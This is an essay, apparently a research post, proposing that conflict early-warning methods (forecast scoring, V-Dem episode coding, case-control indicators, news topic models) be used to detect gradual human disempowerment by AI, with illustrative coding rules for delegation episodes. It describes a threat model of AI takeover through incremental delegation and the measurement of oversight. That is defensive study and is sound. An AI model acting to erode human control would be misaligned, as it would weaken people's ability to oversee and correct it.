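# Adapting conflict early-warning methods to detect gradual loss of human control over AI

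## What conflict early warning is, and what gradual loss of control means

Conflict early warning means estimating where political violence is likely to break out and alerting people who could prevent it, limit it or prepare for it. Governments, international organisations, charities and universities all run early-warning systems. Gradual disempowerment, a much newer idea from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture through many small handovers to AI systems, without a sudden takeover. Each handover delegates to an AI system a decision or task that a person used to handle. If this were happening, somebody would have to notice while people could still act on it, and conflict researchers have decades of experience warning governments of political disasters.

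Work on conflict early warning has been uneven. It sped up in the 1970s, according to *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022), and gained new urgency in the 1990s after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia. After the attacks of September 2001, European governments and the United States moved money and attention to counter-terrorism. The Arab uprisings of the early 2010s surprised many governments, and the wars that followed in Syria and Libya revived interest in prevention.

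### From an event to a response

A warning system works in five steps. Its builders define an event, measure indicators (quantities they expect to change before the event), turn the measurements into an estimate of risk, issue a warning when the estimate crosses a preset alarm threshold, and pass the warning to somebody who can respond.

ConflictForecast, a public website with monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries, illustrates the first three steps. Its makers' paper, *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024), defines armed conflict as 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, or 20 deaths in a country of 40 million. The indicators are the country's past violence and the content of its news coverage, which software condenses from over six million articles into 15 topics. A statistical model trained on data going back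 to 1989 then estimates the probability of armed conflict in the next three months and in the next twelve.

A ministry that uses published conflict forecasts has to decide what probability counts as a warning and what happens next. In the process that Sweijs and Teer recommend, when a forecast crosses a threshold, an analyst writes a short brief in a fixed format and a credible source takes it to decision-makers. They debate whether to act, ideally with agreed criteria and a list of possible interventions, and people closer to the conflict carry out the plan. These steps use up part of the lead time, which is the interval between the warning and the event.

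Early-warning systems differ at every stage, including how far ahead they look. Among the eleven that Sweijs and Teer compared, one warned of floods in Bangladesh about twelve days ahead, while the European Union's system assessed the risk of violent conflict up to four years ahead. Short horizons suit an immediate response, while long ones suit planning but bring more uncertainty. In *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024) also found that systems varied considerably in how they set their key parameters, though they largely agreed on which countries faced the highest risk.

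Three other systems show the range of approaches:

- The Political Instability Task Force began in 1994 at the behest of US Vice President Al Gore, with academics working as consultants to the Central Intelligence Agency, as King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, recount. A Council on Foreign Relations working paper gives its aim as anticipating serious instability two years in advance, and Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, published its global model.
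- VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, and the project description in Uppsala University's *VIEWS* names the university and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) as joint leaders. The forecasts cover the number of deaths in conflicts that involve a state and, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* description, the probability that violence will pass given thresholds.
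- CrisisWatch relies on expert judgement: every month the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, reports on more than 70 conflicts and crises from the analysis of its field staff, as Crisis Group explains. Each entry gets an arrow for deterioration, improvement or no change, and sometimes an alert about the month ahead.

### Scoring the warnings

A warning system can make two kinds of mistake. It can warn of a conflict that never comes (a false positive, or false alarm), or give no warning before one that does (a false negative, or miss). It is correct when it warns and conflict follows (a true positive), or when it gives no warning and no conflict follows (a true negative). The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 country-years, where a country-year is one country over one year. Conflict breaks out in 20 of them, so the base rate, the frequency of conflict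 before taking any indicator into account, is 2%.

| | Conflict broke out | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 15 true positives | 35 false positives | 50 |
| **No warning** | 5 false negatives | 945 true negatives | 950 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of actual conflicts that a warning preceded, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of warnings that a conflict followed, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Seven in ten warnings were false alarms, but a country with a warning was still fifteen times as likely to see conflict as the average country. That may be enough to justify sending a mediator, though not troops.

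Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This system was right in 960 of 1,000 cases, but one that never issued a warning would have been right in 980.

Hit rate and precision both depend on the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more conflicts but usually produces more false alarms. As Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) point out in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, designers therefore have to decide which mistakes they can tolerate. Researchers who want to judge a model separately from that decision often use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false positive rate (here 35 out of 980, or 3.6%) at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that had a conflict than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The invented data contain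 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, so a model that ordered 17,640 of them correctly would have an AUC of 0.9.

A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose there were ten times as many peaceful country-years and the model gave them the same spread of risk scores as before. The AUC and the hit rate would stay the same, but false alarms would rise from 35 to 350, and precision would fall from 30% to about 4%. Mueller and colleagues note, in discussing their own results, that the AUC does not depend on how rare conflict is, and that policymakers should care at least as much about precision.

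The table also counts a warning as a false alarm if it leads a government to act and the action prevents a war, so these cases are grouped with those where the model was wrong. This is one reason to read the forecasts as assessments of risk rather than statements of what will happen, as Mittermaier and Gottwick recommend.

All these scores depend on someone being able to say whether the event happened, which is harder when change is slow. CrisisWatch has already run into this problem. Crisis Group's *Crisis Crunching* (2020) acknowledges that its monthly arrows are poorly suited to gradual deterioration, such as "creeping repression in Burundi". The arrows compare each country with itself one month earlier. In June 2019, Syria could therefore count as unchanged in the middle of a devastating war, while Tunisia, reasonably peaceful but increasingly tense, counted as deteriorating. A country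 that got slightly worse every month for ten years might never be marked as deteriorating.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of gradual loss of human control over AI. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, is that these systems cannot run without people. An institution that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them alive, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders value.

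AI could remove that reason. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn by working, and firms decide what to produce based on what people buy. If AI systems did most of the work, most income would by default no longer go to workers, and what people want would have less influence on what the economy produces. Similarly, a government that raises its revenue from AI companies has less need for productive citizens, and one whose police and army run on machines no longer depends on people who might refuse an order. In culture, a destructive ideology has always needed living followers to spread it, which somewhat limited how much it could harm them. AI systems that write and circulate ideas would weaken that limit.

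The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that such governments are more independent of their citizens, because people who pay little tax take less part in politics and the state can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. The comparison supports the direction of the argument but not its full extent, because an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers.

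In this account, humans can lose control without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Firms delegate to AI because competitors who delegate more are faster and cheaper, and states delegate because they fear falling behind rivals. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, this makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state depends less on them.

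The early stages might also look like success. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. During the relative stage, output could grow quickly, public services improve and crime fall, so anyone watching only those figures would see improvement.

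The argument for gradual loss of control depends heavily on the claim that people lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many countries they keep their pensions and their votes, which suggests that laws and elections can protect people whose labour nobody requires. But their societies still depend on the labour of their children and neighbours. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, nobody has ever seen these systems operate without relying on people, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from the vote and how much from the need for human labour.

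### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology upsets them. He says the feedback loops in these scenarios all reinforce the danger, whereas real societies also generate negative feedback, reactions that slow or reverse the change that provoked them.

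Jedlička names several mechanisms. People respond to what they believe a technology is doing, just as depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Shared beliefs can turn into organised action, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and writers' unions recently bargained and struck over AI. Early decisions can lock a technology into one path for generations, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks. Political systems differ, so the European Union, China and the United States are unlikely to adopt AI at the same speed or in the same way. People who feel something threatens their freedom tend to push back, although others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Jedlička therefore expects branching paths with much open conflict. The mere expectation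 of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology exists, an outcome he calls a "social singularity".

Some of this criticism is fair. Kulveit and colleagues write little about organised conflict, and their claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent" needs more support than a list of incentives. But they argue that those who resist will lose ground to those who do not, rather than assuming that everyone will be passive. A company that insists on close human oversight may become uncompetitive, and if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up being those where the population has the least influence. Restrictions on AI also sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the more tempting they are to evade.

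The historical cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolts are dangerous because soldiers may refuse to fire on the rebels. AI is supposed to remove both dependencies, so these cases cannot show how resistance would fare without them. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario "for an extended period" before a revolt interrupts them.

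That concession makes early warning more useful, whichever side is right about the outcome. People must notice a loss before they can resist it, and they may misunderstand it. Jedlička remarks that the real cause of a wave of lay-offs matters less, politically, than whom the public blames. Reliable measurement could help people resist sooner and direct their resistance at the right target. Differences between countries would also help, because analysts could compare those that delegate heavily to AI with those that do not, instead of watching a single worldwide trend.

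### A field with many cases and a field with none

Kulveit and colleagues ask for measurements of this sort, proposing metrics of human influence for the economy, culture and politics, along with early-warning indicators for feedback loops between them. One of their research priorities is to identify the "key thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised", and conflict early warning seems well placed to help with this. People who discover that they have delegated too much can still stop, change or reverse what AI systems decided before such a point, but after it they might understand their position and lack the means to change it. A useful warning has to come early enough for institutions to act before the tipping point.

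People choose where to set an alarm threshold, and conflict forecasters can base theirs on how often each level of risk led to violence in the past. But a tipping point, if one exists, is a property of the society itself, so forecasters have to discover where it lies.

Conflict researchers have many past cases to learn from. In one test of how well their model anticipated changes in the intensity of violence, Mueller and colleagues used 1,345 escalations, 1,201 de-escalations and 21,344 instances without escalation. From records like these, a model can learn what tends to come before violence, and researchers can count its hits, misses and false alarms. Gradual disempowerment has no completed case, so researchers can't calculate a hit rate, which is the share of actual events that a model predicted. It is unclear how much of a method that learned from thousands of past cases can still work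 when there are none.

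## Defining the event: sudden outbreaks, slow decline and points of no return

Conflict researchers have thousands of past cases because they wrote coding rules, which state what counts as an event and when it began and ended. These rules determine which cases a model is trained on and which of its warnings count as correct. If the rules leave out a kind of harm, the model can score well and still give no warning of it.

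### The Task Force's rules

The Political Instability Task Force listed several kinds of crisis together. For a civil war, Goldstone and colleagues required at least 1,000 deaths in total from conflict involving state forces, at a sustained rate of at least 100 a year. They date the onset to the first year with at least 100 deaths, and the end to the first of three consecutive years with fewer than 100.

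Even for something as visible as a war, this rule works partly in hindsight. A conflict that kills 100 people every year reaches 1,000 deaths only in its tenth year, and its onset is then backdated to the first year. For the first nine years, nobody could tell from the rule alone whether a civil war had begun.

The list also includes adverse regime changes, which are major turns for the worse in a country's political institutions. Most were shifts from democracy towards authoritarian rule. Goldstone and colleagues identified these shifts by a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, a 21-point rating from full autocracy to full democracy. They also counted the collapse of central government (Somalia in the early 1990s), revolutionary takeovers (Iran in 1979) and contested break-ups (Yugoslavia in 1991), but not Czechoslovakia's peaceful split in 1993. The last crises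 on the list are genocides and mass killings of political opponents, which were included even though they often have fewer victims than civil wars.

These crises tend to occur together. A civil war may bring down a government, and mass killings nearly always follow some other kind of instability. Goldstone and colleagues therefore merged events in the same country that overlapped or came less than five years apart, and dated each merged episode from the start of its first event to the end of its last. This gave them 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, of which 71 combined several types. Anyone counting handovers to AI would need a similar rule, because a company that automates its billing in March and its complaints in June has arguably made one change rather than two.

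The three-year limit can miss gradual declines. A country that loses one Polity point a year falls three points in three years, half of what the rule requires. It could fall from the top of the scale to the bottom over twenty years without being recorded as an adverse regime change, as long as nothing more dramatic happened. The limit made sense for a group whose job was to anticipate crises. But gradual disempowerment, by definition, involves no sudden takeover, so a similar rule could miss it entirely.

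### Dating a slow decline

The closest precedent is democratic backsliding, in which leaders weaken courts, the press and elections over several years. Often there is no single day on which democracy ended. According to *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, some earlier researchers looked for the moment when a country stopped being a democracy, while others measured small yearly changes without asking where they led. The paper's dataset records episodes, which are periods of sustained change that may or may not end in a new regime.

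The data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg and which draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections and the freedoms that surround them. The coding of a decline has four steps:

1. A possible episode starts when the index falls by at least 0.01 from one year to the next.
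2. It counts as an episode only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. Anything smaller might be noise.
3. It ends if the index rises by 0.03 in a single year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without another fall of 0.01. The end date is the last year with a fall of at least 0.01.
4. If the country began as a democracy, the outcome is either breakdown or survival. Breakdown means that the country stopped holding multiparty elections, or that its elections were no longer free and fair and it either held one under those conditions or stayed that way for five years.

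These cut-offs appear both in Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, and in the 2025 documentation for the V-Dem Institute's *get_eps*, the software function that finds the episodes. The five-year allowance reflects the usual length of an electoral cycle. An invented country shows how the steps fit together:

| Year | Index | Change | Under the rules |
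|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.80 | – | Last year before the decline |
| 2012 | 0.78 | −0.02 | Possible start |
| 2013 | 0.76 | −0.02 | Total fall of 0.04 |
| 2014 | 0.76 | 0 | A pause, within the five-year allowance |
| 2015 | 0.73 | −0.03 | Total fall of 0.07 |
| 2016 | 0.69 | −0.04 | Total fall of 0.11: an episode, with 2012 as its start |
| 2017 | 0.68 | −0.01 | Last fall |
| 2018 | 0.72 | +0.04 | Recovery: the episode ended in 2017 |

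The decline began in 2012, but nobody applying the rule could have listed it before the 2016 data arrived. Real delays can be much longer. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) added ten countries to the list of those in decline. For two of them, the first recorded falls were years earlier, in 2013 for Croatia and 2016 for Cambodia. In Cambodia, very small yearly losses had finally added up to a substantial one. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year as more experts contribute, so scores and country counts for past years can change. The count for 2021 has since risen to a record 50 countries.

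The label "no decline" is therefore provisional for recent years. A model trained on today's data would treat Cambodia as declining from 2016, which an analyst working in 2017 could not have known. A fair back-test, or trial of a forecasting method on past data, would need to use the editions of the dataset that existed at the time. As a partial remedy, Nord and colleagues publish a watchlist of countries at least three-quarters of the way to the 0.10 threshold and identify "near misses" that are at least halfway. Six of the ten countries newly classed as declining had been in one of these groups the year before.

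Edgell and colleagues label episodes still under way "censored", meaning that the data stop before the episode does, and record the outcome as "uncertain" if a democracy might still break down. Statistics about how declines end depend on how these episodes are counted. Maerz and colleagues found that 65 of the 84 episodes with known outcomes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019 ended in breakdown. Another 11, including those in the United States and India, were undecided in 2019. Counting those 11 as survivals would have raised the survival rate from 23% to 32%, but Nord and colleagues now class India, one of the 11, as an autocracy.

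An episode can also end because there is little democracy left to lose. Russia and Türkiye left the list of declining countries after establishing stable autocratic regimes. Maerz and colleagues date the start of Türkiye's decline to 2007 and the breakdown of its democracy to 2014. A drop in the number of declining countries can therefore be a bad sign. The same would be true of AI, because an organisation that has already handed over every decision will show no further decline in human involvement.

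In a commentary at the back of Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the start and end points "in many respects arbitrary" and prefer to compare all countries over the same fixed period. They have a point, because a country whose index fell by 0.009 every year would never start an episode, yet it would lose 0.45 in fifty years, more than enough to ruin most democracies. The best available defence of the method is to check whether conclusions hold when the cut-offs change, which anyone can do with the V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* software.

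### Experts and objective records

A more basic dispute is whether the worldwide decline is real. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng pointed out that most evidence for it rests on expert judgement. They looked instead at objective indicators, such as how well governing parties and leaders do in elections, and found little sign of global decline over the previous decade. They considered two explanations for the mismatch. Experts may have become biased, perhaps because of widespread talk of democratic decline, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that objective indicators don't detect.

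V-Dem researchers replied that the answer depends heavily on how one defines and measures democracy. More recent V-Dem data fit that reply. Nord and colleagues find the most widespread damage in freedom of expression, with government censorship of the media worsening in 32 of the 44 declining countries. According to the principal investigators' 2026 commentary, the recent global decline does not come from restrictions on who may vote or from worse elections in the places that still hold them. If the decline is instead in freedom of expression, election results could stay much the same while democracy deteriorates.

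This doesn't settle the matter, because the censorship ratings also come from experts and could share the same bias. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, links easily observed features of countries to expert scores. In principle, this can expose bias, since if scores fall where nothing observable has changed, the raters' mood may be the cause. The size of the decline also depends on the summary measure. The global average of the Electoral Democracy Index fell only from 0.485 to 0.483 between 2024 and 2025, and the principal investigators consider some of the report's conclusions overstated.

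Democratic Erosion (2025), in its guide to measures of backsliding, describes a trade-off that also applies to measuring human influence over AI. Subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones can miss important things that are hard to measure. An organisation's records can show how many decisions an AI system made and how often people overrode them, but they are less good at showing whether people paid attention to the decisions they approved. Experts could rate how much influence people still have, but news about AI might sway their ratings. A practical compromise is to define the event by records and add occasional tests that anyone can check, such as switching the system off and seeing whether staff can do the work.

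### Which loss to warn about

People who worry about gradual disempowerment mainly want to avoid a permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines this as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain alive and prosperous. Such a loss is a poor event for a warning system to predict because it could happen only once, and nobody could confirm that it had happened, since a loss that looks permanent may later be reversed.

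Democracies have often recovered from declines that looked final. Nord and colleagues report that countries reversed about 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave, and in three of the ten recoveries now under way, democracy returned soon after it had broken down. These recoveries offer only limited reassurance about AI, because they often depended on elections, courts and mass protest, and AI could weaken the leverage of voters and protesters.

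Losing the ability to reverse a delegation is easier to observe. If a hospital switches off its AI scheduling system for a week and the staff cannot run the wards, the hospital has lost that ability. But a warning issued at that point comes too late for an easy remedy. The loss is also often harmless. Telephone companies, for example, could not go back to manual switchboards next week, and few people would want them to. The loss is more serious when a whole sector can no longer do without AI, or when the delegated decisions concern who gets a loan, a benefit or a prison sentence.

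The earliest possible event is a loss of influence that people could still reverse. It leaves time to act, and it should happen in enough organisations for researchers to count cases. But many of these cases will be sensible choices that everyone involved is happy with. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

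Researchers could use V-Dem's structure to combine the two observable events, treating the loss of influence as the episode and the ability to reverse it as the outcome. They would not code permanence. They could then measure what share of delegation episodes become irreversible, just as Maerz and colleagues counted 65 breakdowns in 84 declines. They could start measuring this in individual organisations within a few years, long before anyone knew the outcome for humanity.

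### A coding rule for a delegation episode

A rule for organisations could look like this. The cut-offs are illustrative, and researchers would need to try them on real records.

1. The unit is one kind of decision in one organisation, such as claims at an insurer.
2. Every quarter, the organisation records the human share: the percentage of these decisions that a person made, or that a person examined and could have changed before they took effect. An approval counts only if the person opened the case file.
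3. There is a delegation episode once the human share is at least 20 percentage points below its highest level since records began, or since the last episode ended. The episode starts in the first quarter after the share was last within two points of that level.
4. The episode ends when the share has risen ten points from its lowest level, or has fallen by less than one point over two years. The end date is the quarter with the lowest share.
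5. Once a year, during the episode and after it, staff handle all decisions of this kind for one working week without AI. The delegation is reversible if they meet the usual deadlines and standards, and irreversible in practice if they fail two tests in a row. Until then, the outcome is undecided.

The third step has no time limit and no minimum yearly fall, so a decline of one point a year in the human share would qualify after twenty years. That is late, but the Task Force's rule would never record a decline at that pace. Where a live test would be dangerous, as in a hospital, staff could work through past cases instead.

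Suppose an insurer requires a clerk to approve every claim after an AI system makes a recommendation. On paper, people decide 100% of claims throughout. But in the computer logs, the share of claims in which the clerk opened the file fell over six quarters from 96% to 95%, 91%, 84%, 79% and 75%. In the sixth quarter the share is 21 points below its peak, so this counts as an episode, which started in the third quarter. If the clerks then process a week of claims without the AI, the delegation is reversible. This verdict seems right, because the clerks still have influence but have stopped using it. The rule would fail if they opened the files without reading them. The insurer could check for this by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the clerks catch.

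The second case is a housing association whose staff decide 1,000 repair requests a month. It introduces an AI service for small faults that tenants never used to report, and the service soon handles 4,000 of them a month. Staff still decide the same 1,000 requests, but the human share of decisions has dropped from 100% to 20%. The rule as written would count this as an episode, although staff have handed none of their work to the AI. The first step therefore needs an extra sentence saying that decisions of a kind nobody made before the AI system arrived form a separate unit. The human share in that unit starts at zero and cannot fall, so no episode is recorded.

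This correction creates another gap, because a lender that uses AI for every decision from its first day never has a delegation episode. If such lenders drive older ones out of business, people could lose most of their influence over lending without any organisation recording a decline. Goldstone and colleagues had a similar problem with newly independent countries, which lacked reliable data from two years before a crisis. They excluded these countries after checking that including them made no significant difference. Excluding new companies would be riskier with AI, because Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to favour the firms that delegate most. The same count therefore has to cover whole sectors as well, for example by tracking the percentage of all loans in a country that a person decided.

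## Choosing indicators

Once a coding rule defines the event a system should warn about, the system's builders have to decide what to measure before the event happens. Conflict researchers usually study past cases, searching national statistics or news reports for whatever tended to come before violence. Intelligence agencies have also asked experts to work out what the early signs of a threat would be, which is possible even if the threat has never occurred.

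### Learning from past crises

The Political Instability Task Force's data contained only 141 crises in about 7,500 country-years. Goldstone and colleagues therefore borrowed the case-control method from medicine, where researchers study uncommon illnesses by comparing people who fell ill with similar people who stayed well.

Goldstone and colleagues had usable data on 117 onsets of instability. For each one, they randomly picked three control countries from the same region that stayed stable around that time. If a crisis began in a sub-Saharan country in 1969, the controls were three sub-Saharan countries with no instability from 1965 to 1971, and the data for all four came from 1967. Without this matching, the model would have compared African countries in crisis with stable ones in Europe and North America, and almost any difference between the continents would have looked like a warning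 sign. The researchers drew three separate sets of controls and got nearly the same results with each.

The final model has four indicators: political regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The table gives their odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups that are alike on the other indicators.

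| Indicator | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5–101 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16.0 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2–17.8 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7–10.2 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low infant mortality (25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9–14.9 |
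| Armed conflict in four or more bordering states | Conflict in fewer than four | 22.0 | 3.4–142 |
| State-led discrimination | No such discrimination | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but either the elections are not fully free and fair or political participation is not fully open. Factionalism means that rival blocs compete for power without compromise, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. If a full autocracy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crisis, an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism would have about a 36 in 1,000 chance. Some of the intervals are very wide because there were few cases. For example, only 11 of the onsets occurred in countries with conflict in four or more neighbouring states.

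With the alarm threshold set so that missed onsets and false alarms occurred at about the same rate, the model correctly classified 80% of the onsets and 82% of the controls. But one in four cases in this sample was a crisis, far more than in the real world, so the share of alarms that would be correct in practice can't be inferred from these percentages alone.

Goldstone and colleagues list 38 other variables that were not statistically significant when added to the four indicators, including economic growth, inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity, corruption and the share of young people. They had expected to need a complicated model, with different indicators for different kinds of crisis, but even neural networks, which can find much more complicated patterns, did not predict substantially better. A rejected variable may still matter. Income and population size helped to predict crises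 in other models but became insignificant alongside the Task Force's indicators, perhaps because infant mortality already reflects much of what income would add.

Indicators like these change slowly. The model was slightly more accurate with data from one year before a crisis than from two, and it was still about 75% accurate with data from four years before. That helps with long-term planning, but it suggests the model is better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis will start.

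### When an indicator contains the event

Factionalism, the strongest indicator in the model, is also the most disputed. It is a category in the Polity data, which the Task Force also used to define adverse regime changes. Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, pointed out that an earlier Polity handbook described factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and mentioned civil war as an extreme form of it. When he removed the affected components from the scale, the link between middling regimes and civil war disappeared. If coders called a country factional because people there were already fighting, the indicator would only detect violence that had already begun.

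Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of political violence and protest to their model. If factionalism had only been a proxy for violence, its odds ratio should have shrunk once the model included violence directly. Neither the odds ratios for regime type nor the model's overall accuracy changed significantly. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but factionalism could still have been a proxy for clashes that the Polity coders knew about and the added measures missed.

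The coders could also have known what happened after the years they scored. *Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers, 2013) reports that one person coded the original data in the mid-1970s, working from historical studies. A score for 1965 could therefore reflect what historians thought of a country after its civil war. Using data from two years before a crisis does not remove this hindsight, because the coder assigned the 1965 score about ten years later. Marshall and colleagues do insist on defining a regime's traits independently of war and its causes, and their short definition of factional competition doesn't mention violence. But they acknowledge that armed challenges to a government can stimulate factionalism.

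A more recent defence of the indicator has a similar weakness. Marshall and Cole (2023), in *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, found that nearly two-thirds of periods of factionalism between 1955 and 2018 led to instability. However, they counted the collapse of central government as a continuation of factionalism, whereas the Task Force counts it as a crisis. This affected eight cases, too few to explain the whole pattern. Their description of advanced factionalism also includes campaigns of terrorism, which are hard to distinguish from the start of a civil war.

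Part of the link between factionalism and adverse regime changes is probably an artifact of how those changes are defined. Most are falls of at least six points on the Polity scale, and a country near the bottom of the scale can't fall that far. The odds ratio between factional partial democracies and full autocracies is 157 for adverse regime changes, but 28.5 for civil wars, which don't have this problem. Factionalism is probably a real warning sign, though a weaker one than the headline figures suggest.

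It would be easy to make the same mistakes with AI. An analyst studying the insurer whose clerks gradually stopped opening the files of claims they approved would get impressive results by using the file-opening rate to predict delegation episodes, because the coding rule defines an episode largely as a fall in that rate. The analyst could fairly use the rate to help predict whether the delegation becomes irreversible, since the yearly test without AI determines that separately. Also, an insurer where people examined only 15% of claims when records began could never show the required 20-point drop, so it would look safer than one where people examined every claim.

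### Signals from the news

Another drawback of slow indicators is that they arrive late. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) says that many standard indicators are available only after a delay, sometimes of several years. Some series stop altogether. The Polity edition listed by Our World in Data, a website that republishes statistics, covers 1800 to 2018, so anyone running the Task Force's model today would need another source for its most important indicator.

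Mueller and Rauh, who also helped build ConflictForecast, used news articles instead. They collected more than four million from three newspapers and two news services, taking any article that named a country or its capital in the title or opening paragraph. They processed the text in two stages.

The first stage is a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One of its groups included "troop", "army" and "deploy", and another included "agreement", "export" and "tariff". The program describes each country's news in a given month as a mixture of 30 such topics, for example 10% military and 5% trade. It uses no information about where violence later broke out. The model reduces several hundred thousand terms to a few dozen numbers, which helps because there are too few outbreaks to learn how each word relates to violence separately. Mueller and Rauh kept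 the number of topics small so that the topics would not simply match particular wars or regions.

The second stage is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts country-months using a series of yes-or-no questions. In one simplified tree, the first question was whether recent coverage of international relations fell below a certain level. If it did, violence broke out the following month in 4.1% of cases, compared with 1.9% if it did not. Further questions divide the cases into smaller groups, and the share of outbreaks in each final group is the tree's estimate of risk. The forest averages 400 trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data, to limit the influence of any single accidental pattern.

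Mueller and Rauh forecast the first month with any battle death after at least one month of peace, a much lower threshold than the Task Force's. The data contained 2,112 of these outbreaks. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they trained the model only on earlier data and compared its forecast with what happened. They tested the news topics alone, three simple measures of the time since a country's last violence at different intensities, and both together. The table shows the AUC for each, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

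| Indicators | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after at least ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all outbreaks of violence, the news added nothing to predictions based on conflict history, because most outbreaks happen in countries that have only recently stopped fighting. Governments already know those countries are dangerous. The hard cases are outbreaks in countries with no recent conflict. Conflict history did not help predict them, and Mueller and Rauh give it a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63, which includes 0.5, the score expected from chance. The news was still informative, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.86. Gradual disempowerment is a hard case for every society, because none has been through it before. An AI monitoring system that scored well overall might only be identifying organisations that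 had already handed over most of their work to AI.

Some of the useful signals were declines in news coverage of particular topics. Before hard cases, the share of coverage about terrorism was almost twice its usual level, but coverage of the economy, trade, transport and international relations tended to shrink. Somebody listing alarming words to search for would probably not have thought to track these shrinking topics.

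Mueller and Rauh also tried a set of indicators based on the Task Force's. These indicators had some predictive power, but much less than conflict history alone, and adding them to the combined model did not consistently improve it. The comparison is a little unfair to the Task Force, which designed its model to anticipate major crises two years ahead rather than the first battle death next month. Still, the result shows that an indicator chosen for one event and lead time may do badly with another.

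More data would not necessarily have helped. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi et al.) used two decades of detailed records on violence in Colombia and Indonesia, along with hundreds of risk factors measured every year. Its models reliably identified places with persistent violence but predicted new outbreaks poorly. News may have been a better predictor in hard cases partly because it changes from month to month, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

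For AI, an indicator that updates monthly would be valuable if companies adopt new systems faster than governments publish statistics. News coverage is a riskier choice, because articles about AI may multiply when the subject is fashionable, while a bank that stops reviewing its automated loan decisions may get no coverage. Records that organisations routinely produce could be available just as quickly and would depend less on what journalists find interesting.

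### Causes and predictors

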